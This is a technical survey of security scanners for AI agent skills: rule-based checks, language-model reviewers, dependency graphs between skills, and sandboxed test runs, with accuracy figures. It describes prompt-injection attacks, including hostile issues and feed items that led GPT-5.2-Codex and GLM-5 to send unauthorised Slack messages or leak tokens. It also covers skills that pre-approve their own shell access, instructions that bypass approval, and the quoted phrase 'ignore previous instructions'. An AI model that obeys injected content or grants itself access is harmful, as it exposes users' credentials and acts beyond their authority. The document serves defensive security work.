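Some rules skip the tracing and report any skill that contains both a source and a sink. These rules are easier to write but raise more false alarms. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) reports that a scan of a library of 163 research skills produced 34 critical findings. Of these, 28 came from three rules that flag any package that both reads an environment variable and makes a network call. Most of the skills with a critical finding openly named a credential-like variable in their headers. The library's maintainers checked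 the 33 critical findings from an earlier scan and confirmed none of them.

Real tracing would not remove all these false alarms. The three lines above form a complete path from a credential to the network, but programs normally log in to services the same way. Tracing does not show whether the server belongs to the user's company or to a thief. Yang and colleagues give the example of clawcall, a skill for making phone calls, which a scanner blocked because the skill sent its key to the service that had issued it.

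### From severities to a verdict

The simplest way to reach a verdict is to base it on a single serious finding. OpenClaw's May 2026 scanner quarantined a draft if it had any critical finding, and recorded warnings without blocking the draft. Cisco's scanner is stricter and blocks on a single high-severity finding.

Hermes also considers where the skill came from. Its guard gives each skill a verdict of safe, caution or dangerous, then looks up the response:

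| Source of the skill | Safe | Caution | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped with Hermes | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| A short list of trusted repositories | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Any other publisher | Allow | Block | Block |
| The user's own agent | Allow | Allow | Ask |

Scanning of agent-written skills is off by default, and the last row applies only if the operator turns it on. "Ask" then returns an error to the agent, which can try again without the flagged content. The policy is less strict for skills written by the user's own agent than for skills from a stranger, even though the agent may have built its skill from a stranger's web page.

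SkillSpector scores a skill by adding 50 points for each critical finding, 25 for each high one, 10 for each medium one and 5 for each low one. If the skill contains executable scripts, the scanner multiplies the total by 1.3. A score of up to 20 means SAFE, 21 to 50 means CAUTION, and anything higher means DO NOT INSTALL.

Suppose deploy.sh reads its access key from the user's SSH folder, where such keys are usually kept, and this is SkillSpector's only finding. Credential access is a high-severity finding, so the score is 25 × 1.3 = 32.5 and the recommendation is CAUTION. Now suppose the author model had written out the full installer command in step 2, which wouldn't change what an agent does when it follows the skill. That adds a second high-severity finding, so the score becomes (25 + 25) × 1.3 = 65 and the recommendation becomes DO NOT INSTALL.

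The thresholds can also treat minor findings as more serious than a critical one. In a skill without scripts, one critical finding scores 50, which is still CAUTION, while eleven low findings score 55, which is above the CAUTION range. NVIDIA has since introduced a minimum score for high-impact findings, but the release notes do not give its value. The published points are only a guide, because NVIDIA's sample report scores a skill with a script and two high findings at 78, while the formula yields 65.

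Raising the severities would not solve the problem of missed attacks. Yang and colleagues looked at a rule in another scanner, skillscan-security, that reports undeclared network access with medium severity. The rule matched 48.3% of malicious skills and 29.3% of harmless ones. If a match were enough to block a skill, the scanner would stop more attacks but also reject more than a quarter of the harmless skills.

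### What rules do well, and where wording misleads them

Scanning with fixed rules is fast. In Yang and colleagues' tests, three of the four rule-only scanners took four seconds or less per skill on average (SkillSpector took about one), while scanners that called a language model took at least 20. A scan that takes only a few seconds can run every time an agent edits a skill.

The same rules also give the same result every time they run on the same files, so a second reviewer can reproduce the scan. Yang and colleagues found that verdicts from model-based scanners could change between identical runs. The one exception in SkillSpector's static pass is that it looks up the skill's software dependencies in OSV.dev, a public database of known vulnerabilities. A skill that passes today can fail next week because someone has reported a flaw in a package it uses.

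Persuasive text in a skill also has no effect on a fixed rule. A skill might claim that the security team has already approved it, which could sway a model that reads the claim, but a regular expression still matches the dangerous command on the next line.

However, a rule matches words regardless of their purpose. A guide that warns "never pipe a download into a shell" and prints the command as an example can trigger the same rule as a skill that runs it. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Security Hardening* (2026), for example, is a marketplace listing for a security-audit skill that contained the phrase "ignore previous instructions". ClawHub sent the skill for human review even though its model had judged it benign. In another scan report for the same skill, ClawHub explained that the match was expected because the skill lists attack phrases to detect them.

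Safety instructions can trigger rules too. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) tested how SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner handle instructions that loosen or tighten human oversight of an agent. Between 23% and 29% of the scanners' flags fell on instructions that tightened oversight, except when Cisco's scanner also used a model, which reduced the share to 13%. One SkillSpector rule matched both "do not auto-approve" and the opposite instruction. A model that adds sensible precautions to a skill it writes could therefore make the skill's scan result worse.

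Developers can narrow their rules to reduce false alarms. Hermes once treated the allowed-tools field as a threat signal, but now records it as a low-severity finding that does not affect the verdict. Its rule about reading secret files no longer matches commands that only write to them. For some of their rules, Gandhi and colleagues discard matches in negated instructions and documented examples of attacks. Such exceptions rely on the scanner to recognise a real warning or example, and text patterns are poor at that.

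### Files the scanner did not read

A scan with no findings means little if the scanner skipped much of the folder. Hermes applies its text rules only to a fixed list of file types. NVIDIA warns that SkillSpector cannot read text in images or analyse compiled and encrypted code, and that it may miss patterns in languages other than English. A scanner can also miss content if it crashes, runs out of time or cuts off a long file.

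The report should therefore list every file in the skill and state which ones the scanner read, which it skipped and why. SkillSpector's report lists each file's type, length and size, and whether it is executable. Since NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.3* (2026), the report also records analysis as skipped when a model returns an unusable answer. If a required scanner is missing, crashes or times out, SkillEvaluator marks the whole run as INCOMPLETE, so software waiting for a pass does not receive one.

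A gap in coverage is not evidence of an attack either. One rule in Cisco's scanner reports insufficient coverage as a high-severity finding, which is enough to block a skill. Yang and colleagues found that this rule rejected harmless skills, and they recommend treating such gaps as uncertainty. An accurate SkillSpector report on deploy-staging would state that the scanner had read both files but that its Python checks did not apply to deploy.sh.

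## Checking a skill's purpose and permissions

Fixed rules can detect a dangerous command, but not whether the skill's purpose justifies running it. Reading a file of passwords is normal for a skill that manages configuration and odd for one that resizes images. Many scanners therefore also use a language model to infer the skill's purpose and compare it with what the skill's instructions and scripts would do.

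### Five questions for the reviewer

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, describe a reviewer of this kind in AI-Infra-Guard, a free security toolkit from Tencent's Zhuque Lab. It has five questions to answer:

1. What does the skill claim to do?
2. Do its installation scripts, code, dependencies and configuration match that purpose?
3. Does it contain hidden instructions or unauthorised behaviour?
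4. What is the worst that could happen if someone installed it?
5. Is the skill as a whole normal, suspicious or malicious?

Before the model starts, ordinary software lists the files and identifies installation scripts, outside addresses and programs. A quick text search then picks out passages such as piped downloads and reads of key folders. The toolkit treats these matches only as leads, which the model follows through the folder by opening files and decoding disguised text. The model never runs the skill. For each problem, it reports where the evidence is, its reasoning, a severity and a suggested fix.

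The stated purpose of deploy-staging is to deploy the current branch to the staging server. Running the tests and deploy.sh, checking the site and restoring the old version all fit that purpose. Step 2 also installs software, which the description doesn't mention. The skill doesn't hide any actions, but in the worst case, whoever controls the installer's address could run any code on the user's machine. "Suspicious" is therefore a reasonable answer to the fifth question. A model can reach that answer from the plain sentence in step 2, which the text patterns miss.

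Yang, Zheng and colleagues consider the middle category particularly important, because many skills contain dangerous patterns whose intent remains unclear. If the planted line about the configuration file had survived in deploy-staging, its intent would have been unclear too, because a deployment skill may well have to send such a file somewhere, and the skill's text does not show who owns the address. AI-Infra-Guard looks up addresses and programs in Tencent's threat intelligence service, which helps if someone has already reported them, but not if the address is new.

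The comparison also depends on a trustworthy description. In a machine-authored skill, the author model writes the description and the steps from the same material, so a poisoned step can end up in both. For example, a description that mentions sending the configuration file would match a step that sends it. The user's original request, if the reviewer has it, is a better standard for checking the steps.

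A skill can do exactly what its user wants and still be unsafe. Gandhi and colleagues found such a skill in the repository of Streamlit, a Python library for building web applications. It tells the agent to treat the text of a GitHub issue as the specification for a new feature and to work without pausing for approval. Anyone who can write in the issue can therefore direct the agent. For this reason, their reviewer checks who controls each action and whether it goes beyond what the user authorised.

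### Protecting the reviewer from the skill

The reviewer is a language model reading untrusted text, which may contain instructions to drop a finding or declare the review finished. Developers use several protections against this, but each has a gap.

Limiting the reviewer's tools limits the damage it can do if an attacker manipulates it. The reviewer that Gandhi and colleagues built has no tools, so it cannot run commands, browse or open files, and it sees only the text that the software selects for it. The scanner never executes its reply. Tencent's reviewer needs tools to explore the skill's folder, so the software restricts it to an approved set, keeps it inside that folder and caps how much it can read, which means it may miss the end of a long file. In both designs, a manipulated model can still return a false all-clear, which may be all the attacker wants.

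Scanners are also designed to keep the skill's text separate from the reviewer's task. The model is prompted to treat the text as data and not to follow instructions in it. AI-Infra-Guard's skill reviewer extends the approach of its auditor for tool servers. In that auditor, file contents enter the conversation as material to analyse, and the software prevents them from adding tasks or ending the review. The contents can still influence the model's judgment, because a model receives instructions and data in the same input. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test their scanner against skills written to manipulate it.

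A fixed output format lets ordinary code check the reply. The scanner of Gandhi and colleagues counts a reported problem only if it belongs to one of seven predefined kinds of behaviour and the reply includes an explanation of which boundary the instruction crosses and a quotation of the exact passage. A reply that only declares the skill approved fails the check, but an empty list of problems passes even if the skill is unsafe. Scanners also handle malformed replies differently. Tencent's auditor for tool servers discards findings with missing fields, which could lose a real problem, while the scanner of Gandhi and colleagues marks the review as incomplete. The second approach is safer because the reader of the report learns that something went wrong.

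Completeness checks look for text that the model never received. When Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 public skills, 34 had more than 120,000 characters of instructions, too many for the reviewer. Their report format distinguishes a skipped review from one that found nothing. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a commercial scanner, still in beta, that also checks its models' results for completeness and consistency. It does this to detect whether a skill has manipulated one of the models. These checks can confirm that the model received the text and returned a proper answer, but not that it considered every line.

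A second model can check the first one's work. Gandhi and colleagues send every suspected problem in a single skill to a verifier, which must answer yes to three questions:

- Does the behaviour occur at the cited place as a working part of the skill, and not as a warning or an example?
- Can content from a source outside the user's control determine what the agent does there?
- Would the result exceed the authority that the user granted?

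The verifier has to support each answer with a quotation, and the software compares the quotations with the files. If none match, it rejects the finding. On a benchmark of 556 skills, this step cut false alarms from 33.5% of harmless skills to 4.6%, while the share of unsafe skills detected fell only from 96.5% to 96.0%.

Quotations guard against invented problems but not missed ones. The verifier also reads excerpts from the same untrusted skill, and the scanner drops any suspected problem that the verifier rejects or is unsure about. This includes problems found by fixed rules, which the first reviewer cannot delete. It would be more cautious to keep the uncertain cases and show them to a person.

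The last protection is to leave the final decision to ordinary code. In JFrog's product, the models classify a skill as safe, suspicious or malicious, and the software assigns high severity to suspicious skills and critical severity to malicious ones. The customer can set a policy that blocks downloads of critical skills and sends an alert for high-severity ones. Text in a skill cannot change the policy, but it may change the classification that the policy acts on. The code should therefore also use facts that the model does not control, such as a fixed-rule finding or an incomplete review.

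### What a skill can reach

A skill's purpose also helps determine what access it should have. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. A Red Hat article from March 2026 applies this principle to agents: an agent should never have more permissions than its user, and should ideally have a smaller set derived from the task.

A skill may get access through the agent to a shell, files, network connections, credentials and other tools, such as one that sends messages. The shell is the most important because it gives access to most of the others. A shell command can do anything the user's account can do, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. For example, Anthropic notes that limiting Claude Code's web-fetching tool to one site does not keep the agent off other sites if it can still run curl in the shell.

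The Agent Skills specification has only two fields for declaring any of this, allowed-tools and a free-text compatibility field in which an author can write that a skill needs internet access. Some products add other fields. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, a skill can list the programs, environment variables and settings it requires. OpenClaw checks that they exist before it makes the skill available, but does not confine the skill to them. Nous Research describes a similar field in Hermes, which hides a skill when a tool it needs is missing.

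Declaring a credential can widen access to it. If the user has configured a key for a skill, OpenClaw places the key in the environment of the agent's main process for the whole run, where other commands in that run may be able to read it. The key does not enter the sandbox, so this risk concerns commands that run outside it.

All other access is implicit in the instructions and scripts. For example, the header of deploy-staging doesn't mention the access key that deploy.sh uses. A scanner can compare the declarations with the code. OpenClaw's *Skill format* explains that the ClawHub marketplace does this and reports a mismatch if the code uses a key that the header omits. This encourages accurate declarations, but a skill that declares far more access than it needs will also match.

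Gandhi and colleagues run a comparable check for network use, file access, environment variables and starting other programs. The check does not run on skills that have no declaration. It reported no mismatches in the 1,587 public skills, but this is weak evidence that their declarations were accurate, because a skill without a declaration also produces no mismatch.

### What allowed-tools does

In the Agent Skills specification, the tools listed in a skill's allowed-tools field are "pre-approved". Claude Code treats them that way, and so does GitHub Copilot, which, according to GitHub, uses listed tools without asking for confirmation and asks before using the rest. Red Hat instead takes the field to mean what its name suggests, that a skill may use only the listed tools, and recommends it to limit what an injected instruction can do.

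Support also varies within one company's products. Anthropic's *Agent Skills in the SDK*, a manual for developers who build their own agents on Claude, says the field has no effect in the SDK. Where it works, a longer list means fewer permission prompts, and an empty list is the most cautious setting.

The model that writes a skill also writes its header, so it can remove the permission prompts for the skill's own commands. Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad access, and that Claude Code applies the header's permission field even in a project folder the user has never marked as trusted. GitHub advises people to pre-approve shell access only if they have reviewed the skill and its scripts and fully trust the source.

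In Claude Code, a SKILL.md file can also contain commands that run when the skill loads, with their output replacing them in the text. Anthropic says they run before the model sees the skill, so the model can't refuse them. Claude Code first checks them against the permission rules, but the allowed-tools field in the header can pre-approve them, so a reviewer should read the header and the commands together. An organisation can turn these commands off and make Claude Code ignore allowed-tools in personal and project skills.

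Claude Code restricts tools through a separate header field, disallowed-tools, and through rules in the user's or organisation's settings. The field removes tools until the user's next message. It can prevent accidents, but the author of a hostile skill would leave it out. The settings rules are stronger because, as Anthropic explains, Claude Code enforces them regardless of what the model has read. It checks rules that deny an action first, then rules that require the user's approval, then rules that allow it, so a skill's allowed-tools entry cannot override a denial.

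Even a rule that denies a shell command can fail to block it, because the rule matches the command's text and the same program can be run with a command written differently. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for firm limits on files and network connections. OpenClaw gives similar advice about its list of which skills each agent may see, since that list does not limit the shell. Anthropic's SDK also has such a list, which Anthropic calls "a context filter, not a sandbox" because the agent can still open a hidden skill's files.

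### Requested and needed access in deploy-staging

The table compares what deploy-staging can obtain on an unprotected machine with what a staging deployment needs.

| Access | Requested or implied | Needed | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Every command, without a prompt | The tests, deploy.sh, a check of the site and the command that restores the old version | Pre-approval of all other commands |
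| Files | Everything the user can read or change | The project, its build folder and the deployment key | Private files, other projects, and instruction files such as AGENTS.md |
| Network | Any address | The staging server and the sources of any packages the build needs | All other addresses |
| Credentials | The user's own access key, and any others the shell can reach | A key that works only for staging deployments | Access to other servers and accounts |
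| New software | Whatever the installer's server sends | A known version of the deployment tool, if it is missing | Running an unseen installer |
| Other tools | None | None | None |

Only the first row comes from a declaration. The reviewer has to infer the rest from the steps, the script and the machine's settings. Whether a permission is needed also depends partly on facts outside the folder, such as whether the build downloads packages.

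Replacing the general Bash entry with the test command and the path of deploy.sh would restore the prompt for other commands, but the script would still run with all of the user's access. The path entry would also approve whatever the file contains, including later changes. A key that works only on the staging server and a sandbox that can reach only the necessary addresses would give better protection. Step 2 could tell the agent to stop and ask the user to install the missing tool.

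### Why skills that pass alone can fail together

Even when each skill is limited to what it needs, an agent can create risks by combining them. In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi and colleagues define a composite vulnerability as a weakness that arises between two or more skills that are harmless or low-risk on their own.

They give an example with two skills by different authors. A backup skill copies the user's access keys into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill uploads recent files from the same folder to a public clipboard service, because its author assumed that the folder would contain only diagnostic files. Both skills have a legitimate purpose. But if an attacker uses a web page to persuade the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, the keys become public, even though the attacker has not changed either skill.

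The threat model assumes that the attacker controls only material the agent reads, such as a web page or an issue, and cannot edit the skills or the agent's software. It also assumes that a skill's tool declarations do not isolate it from other skills. A user who approves two skills separately has not authorised every transfer of data between them.

The scanner takes a new skill and the set of skills already installed, and builds a directed graph of their dependencies. Each skill is a node, with labels for abilities such as reading sensitive data, receiving untrusted input or sending data out. An arrow from one skill to another means that the second may depend on the first. There are five kinds of dependency:

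- The first skill writes a file that the second reads.
- The first skill sets an environment variable that the second reads.
- The first skill calls the second by name.
- The agent carries information from the first skill to the second in its conversation.
- The second skill acts on a decision that the first one made.

Code analysis finds the first three by matching file paths, variable names and skill names. For the other two, the scanner looks for structural signs, such as one skill that returns a list of targets and another that changes whatever target it receives. A language model can then propose dependencies that the code analysis missed.

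Seven rules search the finished graph. The rule for leaked data looks for a path *u*₀ → *u*₁ → … → *uₖ* in which *u*₀ reads sensitive data and *uₖ* sends data out, with at most six arrows and no skill visited twice. In the example, the backup skill is *u*₀, the debugging skill is *u*₁, and the arrow between them comes from the shared folder. Three other rules look for untrusted input that reaches another skill's instructions or commands, a skill that chooses the targets of another's actions, and a skill that calls another with broader permissions. Two more look for unsafe uses of a shared file and undeclared abilities. The last looks for a skill whose approval replaces a check that another skill's action would otherwise need.

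A verifier then examines each path. It must quote evidence that each skill on the path produces a value the next one uses, that the agent can pass that value on without the user choosing it, and that the final action exceeds what the user authorised.

### Results on public skills and test sets

Gandhi and colleagues collected the skills in the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contained skills. After removing 610 translated or repeated copies, they had 1,587. The checks on individual skills reported 59 problems in 43 of them. Three outside analysts confirmed 53 of the problems (89.8%), which came from 41 distinct weaknesses. Of these weaknesses, 21 let injected content control the code or commands that ran, eight bypassed a required approval, five let outside text become instructions in later sessions, four wrote to sensitive folders, and three leaked data or credentials.

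The analysts rated 41 of the 53 confirmed findings as low severity, 11 as medium and one as high. None of the affected skills was malicious. The model's review of the instructions produced 37 of the confirmed findings, data-flow analysis of the code produced 14, and fixed text patterns produced two. Reading the instructions for meaning therefore found far more of the unintended weaknesses in popular skills than matching their wording did.

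How much the scanner missed is less clear. The analysts read 52 skills in full and found nine problems, eight of which the scanner had reported. But these skills came from repositories where the scanner had already found something, so the result probably overstates how much it catches. The problem it missed involved text that a skill manager downloads during installation and that later becomes standing instructions for the agent.

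To test combinations of skills, the group adapted SCR-Bench, a benchmark that runs skills together in a sandbox and records whether harm occurs. They assembled 668 risky sets and 657 harmless ones. The table compares their scanner with SkillsGuard, an existing scanner that they ran in three configurations, and with a language model that read each set without a dependency graph.

| Method | Risky sets found (of 668) | Harmless sets flagged (of 657) |
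|---|---|---|
| The group's scanner | 665 | 9 |
| SkillsGuard with a model, low threshold | 663 | 214 |
| Language model alone | 657 | 362 |
| SkillsGuard, text patterns | 551 | 71 |
| SkillsGuard with a model, high threshold | 499 | 56 |

Even without a graph, a model reading the skills together finds nearly all the risky sets, but it also flags more than half of the harmless ones. The graph and the verifier therefore help mainly by reducing false alarms.

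The graph still depends heavily on a model. In a separate test on 485 of the sets, code analysis alone found 146 of 267 risky sets and raised no false alarms, but it missed all 117 cases of confusion over who had authorised an action. Adding the model's proposed dependencies raised the share found from 54.7% to 99.2%, with false alarms on 7.0% of harmless sets. The verifier reduced false alarms to 2.4% but also lowered the share found to 95.4%. All these figures come from one benchmark, the only public one with labelled combinations. Gandhi and colleagues did not test skills designed to deceive the scanner.

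In the public collection, the scanner found two real combinations, involving four skills that had each passed the individual checks. One pairs a skill that retrieves old Claude Code conversations with another developer's skill that posts to Slack, a workplace chat service. The two share no files or variables, and only the model proposed the dependency. If an old conversation contains a hostile GitHub issue, the issue's text can re-enter the agent's context and cause the agent to send a message to Slack. In a sandbox with shell commands pre-approved, GPT-5.2-Codex sent the unauthorised message in two of 12 runs, and GLM-5 followed the injected instruction in seven of 12.

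The other combination, from the Hermes repository, pairs a feed monitor with a diagnostic skill that holds a login token. A hostile feed item can supply an address. If the agent passes that address to the diagnostic skill, the skill sends the token there. The attack worked in five of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and six of 12 with GLM-5. Newer models may resist it more often, but the two skills together would still make it possible.

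An approval based on such a scan applies only to the set of skills the scanner examined. Agents that write and revise their own skills change that set often, and each change can create a new path through skills that have not changed.

### Repairing the weaknesses

The scanner also proposes repairs, which can be a substitute skill, a change to the instructions or code, or a stricter setting in the agent's software. Gandhi and colleagues tested repairs for the 53 confirmed problems and the two combinations, replaying each attack three times and checking that the legitimate task still worked. The repairs for 47 of the 55 blocked every replay and preserved the task. Six gave partial protection, and the researchers could not test the other two because of the sandbox's network limits.

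Three failed replays on their own are weak evidence that a repair worked. An attack that succeeds in two of 12 runs, as the Slack attack did with GPT-5.2-Codex, will fail three times in a row by chance about 58% of the time ((10/12)³ ≈ 0.58). The group therefore counted a repair as effective only if they also had evidence that it had taken effect.

Of the selected repairs, 37 changed a skill's instructions, and 20 of those also needed a stricter setting. An added instruction to ask for confirmation counts as only partial protection, because injected text could make the agent ignore it.

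The repair for the Slack combination shows what a stricter setting can add. The original skill sent messages through the shell, so a user who had pre-approved shell commands had also pre-approved messages. The scanner evaluated eight replacements and chose one from Slack's developers that sends messages through a separate tool. The user can then keep shell commands pre-approved and require confirmation for each message.

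## How often scanners are right, and what test runs add

A scanner can miss an unsafe skill, and it can flag a harmless one. To measure these errors, people have to label a set of skills by hand without seeing the scanner's output. *Agent Skills in the Wild* includes such a test of its own detector, which combines text patterns with a language model's judgment. Two security researchers labelled 200 public skills and judged 63 of them vulnerable. The detector flagged 52 of these 63 and 8 of the other 137. The counts give three measures:

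- The detection rate is the share of unsafe skills that the scanner flags, here 52 ÷ 63 = 82.5%. Researchers also call it recall or sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills that the scanner flags, here 8 ÷ 137 = 5.8%.
- Precision is the share of flagged skills that are actually unsafe, here 52 ÷ 60 = 86.7%.

The detection rate and the false-positive rate should stay about the same on another collection of similar skills. Precision can change a lot, because it also depends on what share of the skills are vulnerable. Nearly a third of this sample was vulnerable. If only one skill in a hundred were vulnerable, most of the same detector's alarms would be false.

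All three measures also depend on the labels. The two researchers initially disagreed on 34 of the 200 skills, mostly over whether some code was a normal feature or a possible attack. A difference of a few points between two scanners may therefore only reflect who labelled the skills.

### How common unsafe public skills are

*Agent Skills in the Wild* applied its detector to 31,132 skills collected in December 2025 from two community marketplaces, skills.rest and SkillsMP, and flagged 26.1% of them. About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the total) had only low-severity problems, such as relying on a software package without specifying its version. Another 8.1% of the total had medium-severity problems, and 5.2% contained a high-severity pattern, which the study describes as strongly suggesting malicious intent.

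Severity depends on the type of pattern, not the author's purpose, so that description goes beyond the evidence. For example, the high-severity list includes downloading a script from the internet and running it, so deploy-staging would count towards the 5.2% even though nobody meant any harm. When the researchers read the 87 riskiest skills themselves, they found clear signs of malice in 23.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a much stricter test. The team, which shares several members with the team behind *Agent Skills in the Wild*, collected 98,380 skills from the same two marketplaces a month later. They used text patterns and a model to pick out 4,287 suspicious skills, then ran each for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment with fake passwords and keys. They saw a warning sign in 762 cases, such as the skill sending out the fake credentials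 or connecting to an address that its documentation did not mention. Two researchers then studied the logs and code and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of those collected. The marketplaces have since removed all 157.

The 5.2% and 0.16% figures describe the same marketplaces a month apart. They differ by a factor of more than 30 mainly because the definition changed. The higher figure counts skills with risky patterns in their files, while the lower one counts skills with harmful behaviour that researchers observed and judged intentional. The true share of malicious skills probably lies between the two, since pattern matching flags some harmless skills and short test runs miss some malicious ones.

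A single publisher can also change such a figure. One produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills, using a template to impersonate different brands. Without that publisher, the share would have been 0.07%. Near-copies can distort accuracy tests too, because a detector trained on one copy will recognise the rest. The benchmark in *SkillScreen* (2026), a study of a screening model, therefore groups malicious skills with similar structures into 4,575 families. One of its test procedures never puts members of the same family in both the training and test data.

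Marketplaces' own scan results vary even more. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report in *Context Matters* that in March 2026 the scanners on ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills, compared with 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. For 2,887 flagged cases in which the skill was part of a GitHub repository, the team compared the skill with the documentation and code around it. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This suggests that most of the flags were false alarms, although an attacker who controls a repository can also write documentation to match a malicious skill.

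None of these figures measures how often machine-authored skills are unsafe. Many public skills may have been written with AI, but the studies did not count those separately, and skills that agents keep in their own libraries never reach a marketplace. The causes of harm also differ, because a user's own agent has no motive to attack its user. The main experiment by Mao and colleagues does not measure this rate either, because it included deliberately malicious learning tasks.

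### Scanners compared with human judgment

ClawHub shows results from several scanners beside each skill. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) of Monash University compared three of them with human judgment: a scanner based on a language model, a static analyser, and VirusTotal, which collects results from many antivirus programs. They were not testing a scanner of their own. Two annotators with software security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scan results. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is a lower bar than judging it malicious.

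| Scanner | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.1% | 18.7% | 67.4% |
| Static analysis | 21.7% | 4.6% | 74.8% |
| VirusTotal | 25.1% | 15.5% | 50.7% |

The model found the most skills of concern, but it also raised the most false alarms. A clean result from all three scanners was weak evidence of safety, because the annotators would still have flagged about 24% of the skills that passed. The sample is small and the margins of error are wide, so the static analyser's precision could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 92%. The 180 skills also came from only 276 whose files Xiong and Zhang could match exactly to an archived copy, so the rates may not hold for the whole marketplace.

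*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compares three scanners (SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a static analyser) on a much larger set of 67,453 ClawHub skills. It has no human labels, so it measures how often the scanners agree, not how accurate they are. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of those, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner, and only 468 skills were flagged by all three.

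The scanners' results differ partly because they check for different things. VirusTotal mostly recognises known malware in the files, while SkillSpector looks for risks such as excessive permissions and undisclosed behaviour. ClawHub gives each skill a final verdict, which almost always came from the model GPT-5.5. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub labelled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of the 25,504 labelled suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%.

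The model had seen the scan results before it reached these verdicts, so they are not an independent check. The pattern still matters for agent-written skills because an antivirus service is unlikely to have a record of a deploy.sh that an agent wrote an hour ago. A clean VirusTotal result is therefore weak evidence that the file is safe.

### Snyk's comparison and one user's scan

The security company Snyk tested its own scanner on three groups of skills in February 2026. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, scanned the 100 most-used skills on Skills.sh and 3,984 skills from ClawHub. They reported separately on 76 of the ClawHub skills, which they had confirmed by hand as malicious. The table shows the share of each group in which the scanner found each problem.

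| Problem | Top 100 on Skills.sh | ClawHub | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0% | 2.6% | 91% |
| Malicious code | 0% | 5.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious downloads | 0% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Unsafe handling of credentials | 5% | 7.1% | 63% |
| Secrets written into the skill | 0% | 0.7% | 32% |
| Reading content from strangers | 9% | 17.7% | 54% |
| Dependencies that can change after review | 2% | 2.9% | 21% |
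| Direct access to money | 2% | 8.7% | 10% |
| Changes to system services | 3% | 7.6% | 39.5% |

Snyk rates the top three problems as critical. The scanner found at least one of them in 13.4% of the ClawHub skills, all of the malicious skills and none of the popular ones. Separating the malicious skills from the popular ones was an easy test, because the team found the 76 malicious skills by reviewing skills that the same scanner had flagged. A malicious skill that the scanner missed could not have entered the group. Finding no false alarms in 100 skills is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

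The ClawHub column is harder to interpret because the team did not have time to review all 534 skills with a critical finding. They confirmed 76, or 14%, so the scanner's precision there could be 14% or higher. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for a test set they chose themselves, and they warn against comparing the two marketplaces because they did not scan all of Skills.sh. They put the number of skills on that site at more than a million in *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a web version of the study that recommends Snyk's scanner to users.

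Another scanner, SkillSpector, did less well in a small test by a user. In September 2026, Alfred Churchill of Workloft Labs ran it on 53 skills installed at the company, using only its fixed rules and no language model. Churchill (2026), in *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete*, reports that it rated 15 skills as safe, 23 as needing caution and 15 as "do not install". Almost all of the last 15 were official plugins from the companies that made the tools. The six skills Workloft had written itself all passed.

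One plugin received a high-severity prompt-injection finding for a warning that quoted an example, and another received a data-leak finding for evaluation scripts that read environment variables and started other programs. If all 53 skills were harmless, blocking every "do not install" result would give a false-positive rate of 28%. But Churchill describes only two of the false alarms in detail, and Gandhi and colleagues found weaknesses in popular repositories, so an official plugin could have one too. Churchill recommends running the scanner on every new skill, reading each finding and never letting the scanner block a skill automatically. The maintainers of the research library described in *Scientific Agent Skills* also ask users to check a finding against the skill before acting on it.

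### What a test run observes

Disguised skills have passed several widely used scanners, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. Such disguises are less likely to get a skill through a test run, because the test checks what happens when an agent uses the skill in a sandbox.

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDetonate, a tool from July 2026 that gives a skill to an ordinary coding agent in an isolated environment and lets the agent follow the instructions as a user's agent would. Monitoring software records system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system when they read or write a file, start another program or use the network. The verdict is based on these records, not on the agent's opinion of the skill. A skill that steals a key has to cause such requests, even if its text looks harmless.

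SkillDetonate also covers instructions that first appear during the run. If the skill writes a new instruction file into its own folder, the tool passes that file to the agent in the same session, so the agent follows it too.

Like the taint tracking that some scanners apply to code, SkillDetonate follows private data to see whether it leaves the machine. It places a virtual file system between the sandbox and the files. Files in the skill's own folder open normally. A file on a list of sensitive locations, such as the user's SSH folder, returns a marker like "#data1" in place of its contents, so the skill never receives a real secret. Other files appear not to exist. SkillDetonate then follows the marked data in three places:

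- **Between programs.** If a program reads a marked file, every file it writes afterwards counts as marked too. This works even if the program compresses or encrypts the data, because the tool tracks which program read and wrote each file.
- **Inside a program.** The tool follows individual values, so it can still recognise marked data that a script encodes before sending.
- **In the agent's conversation.** The model has seen only the marker, never the secret. If the marker appears in a later command or message, that text must have come from the sensitive file.

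Two rules turn these observations into findings. The confidentiality rule flags marked data that reaches a network address not on a trusted list. After the agent has read the skill, the integrity rule flags writes outside a set of permitted folders, as well as programs that the skill downloads or runs from an untrusted source.

In a test of deploy-staging, deploy.sh would request the access key and receive a marker. If it then sent the marked data to the staging server, SkillDetonate would report a leak unless the operator had listed that server as trusted. Step 2 would break the integrity rule if the agent ran the installer from an unlisted source. The operator therefore has to list the addresses and folders the skill may use.

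### Results and cost

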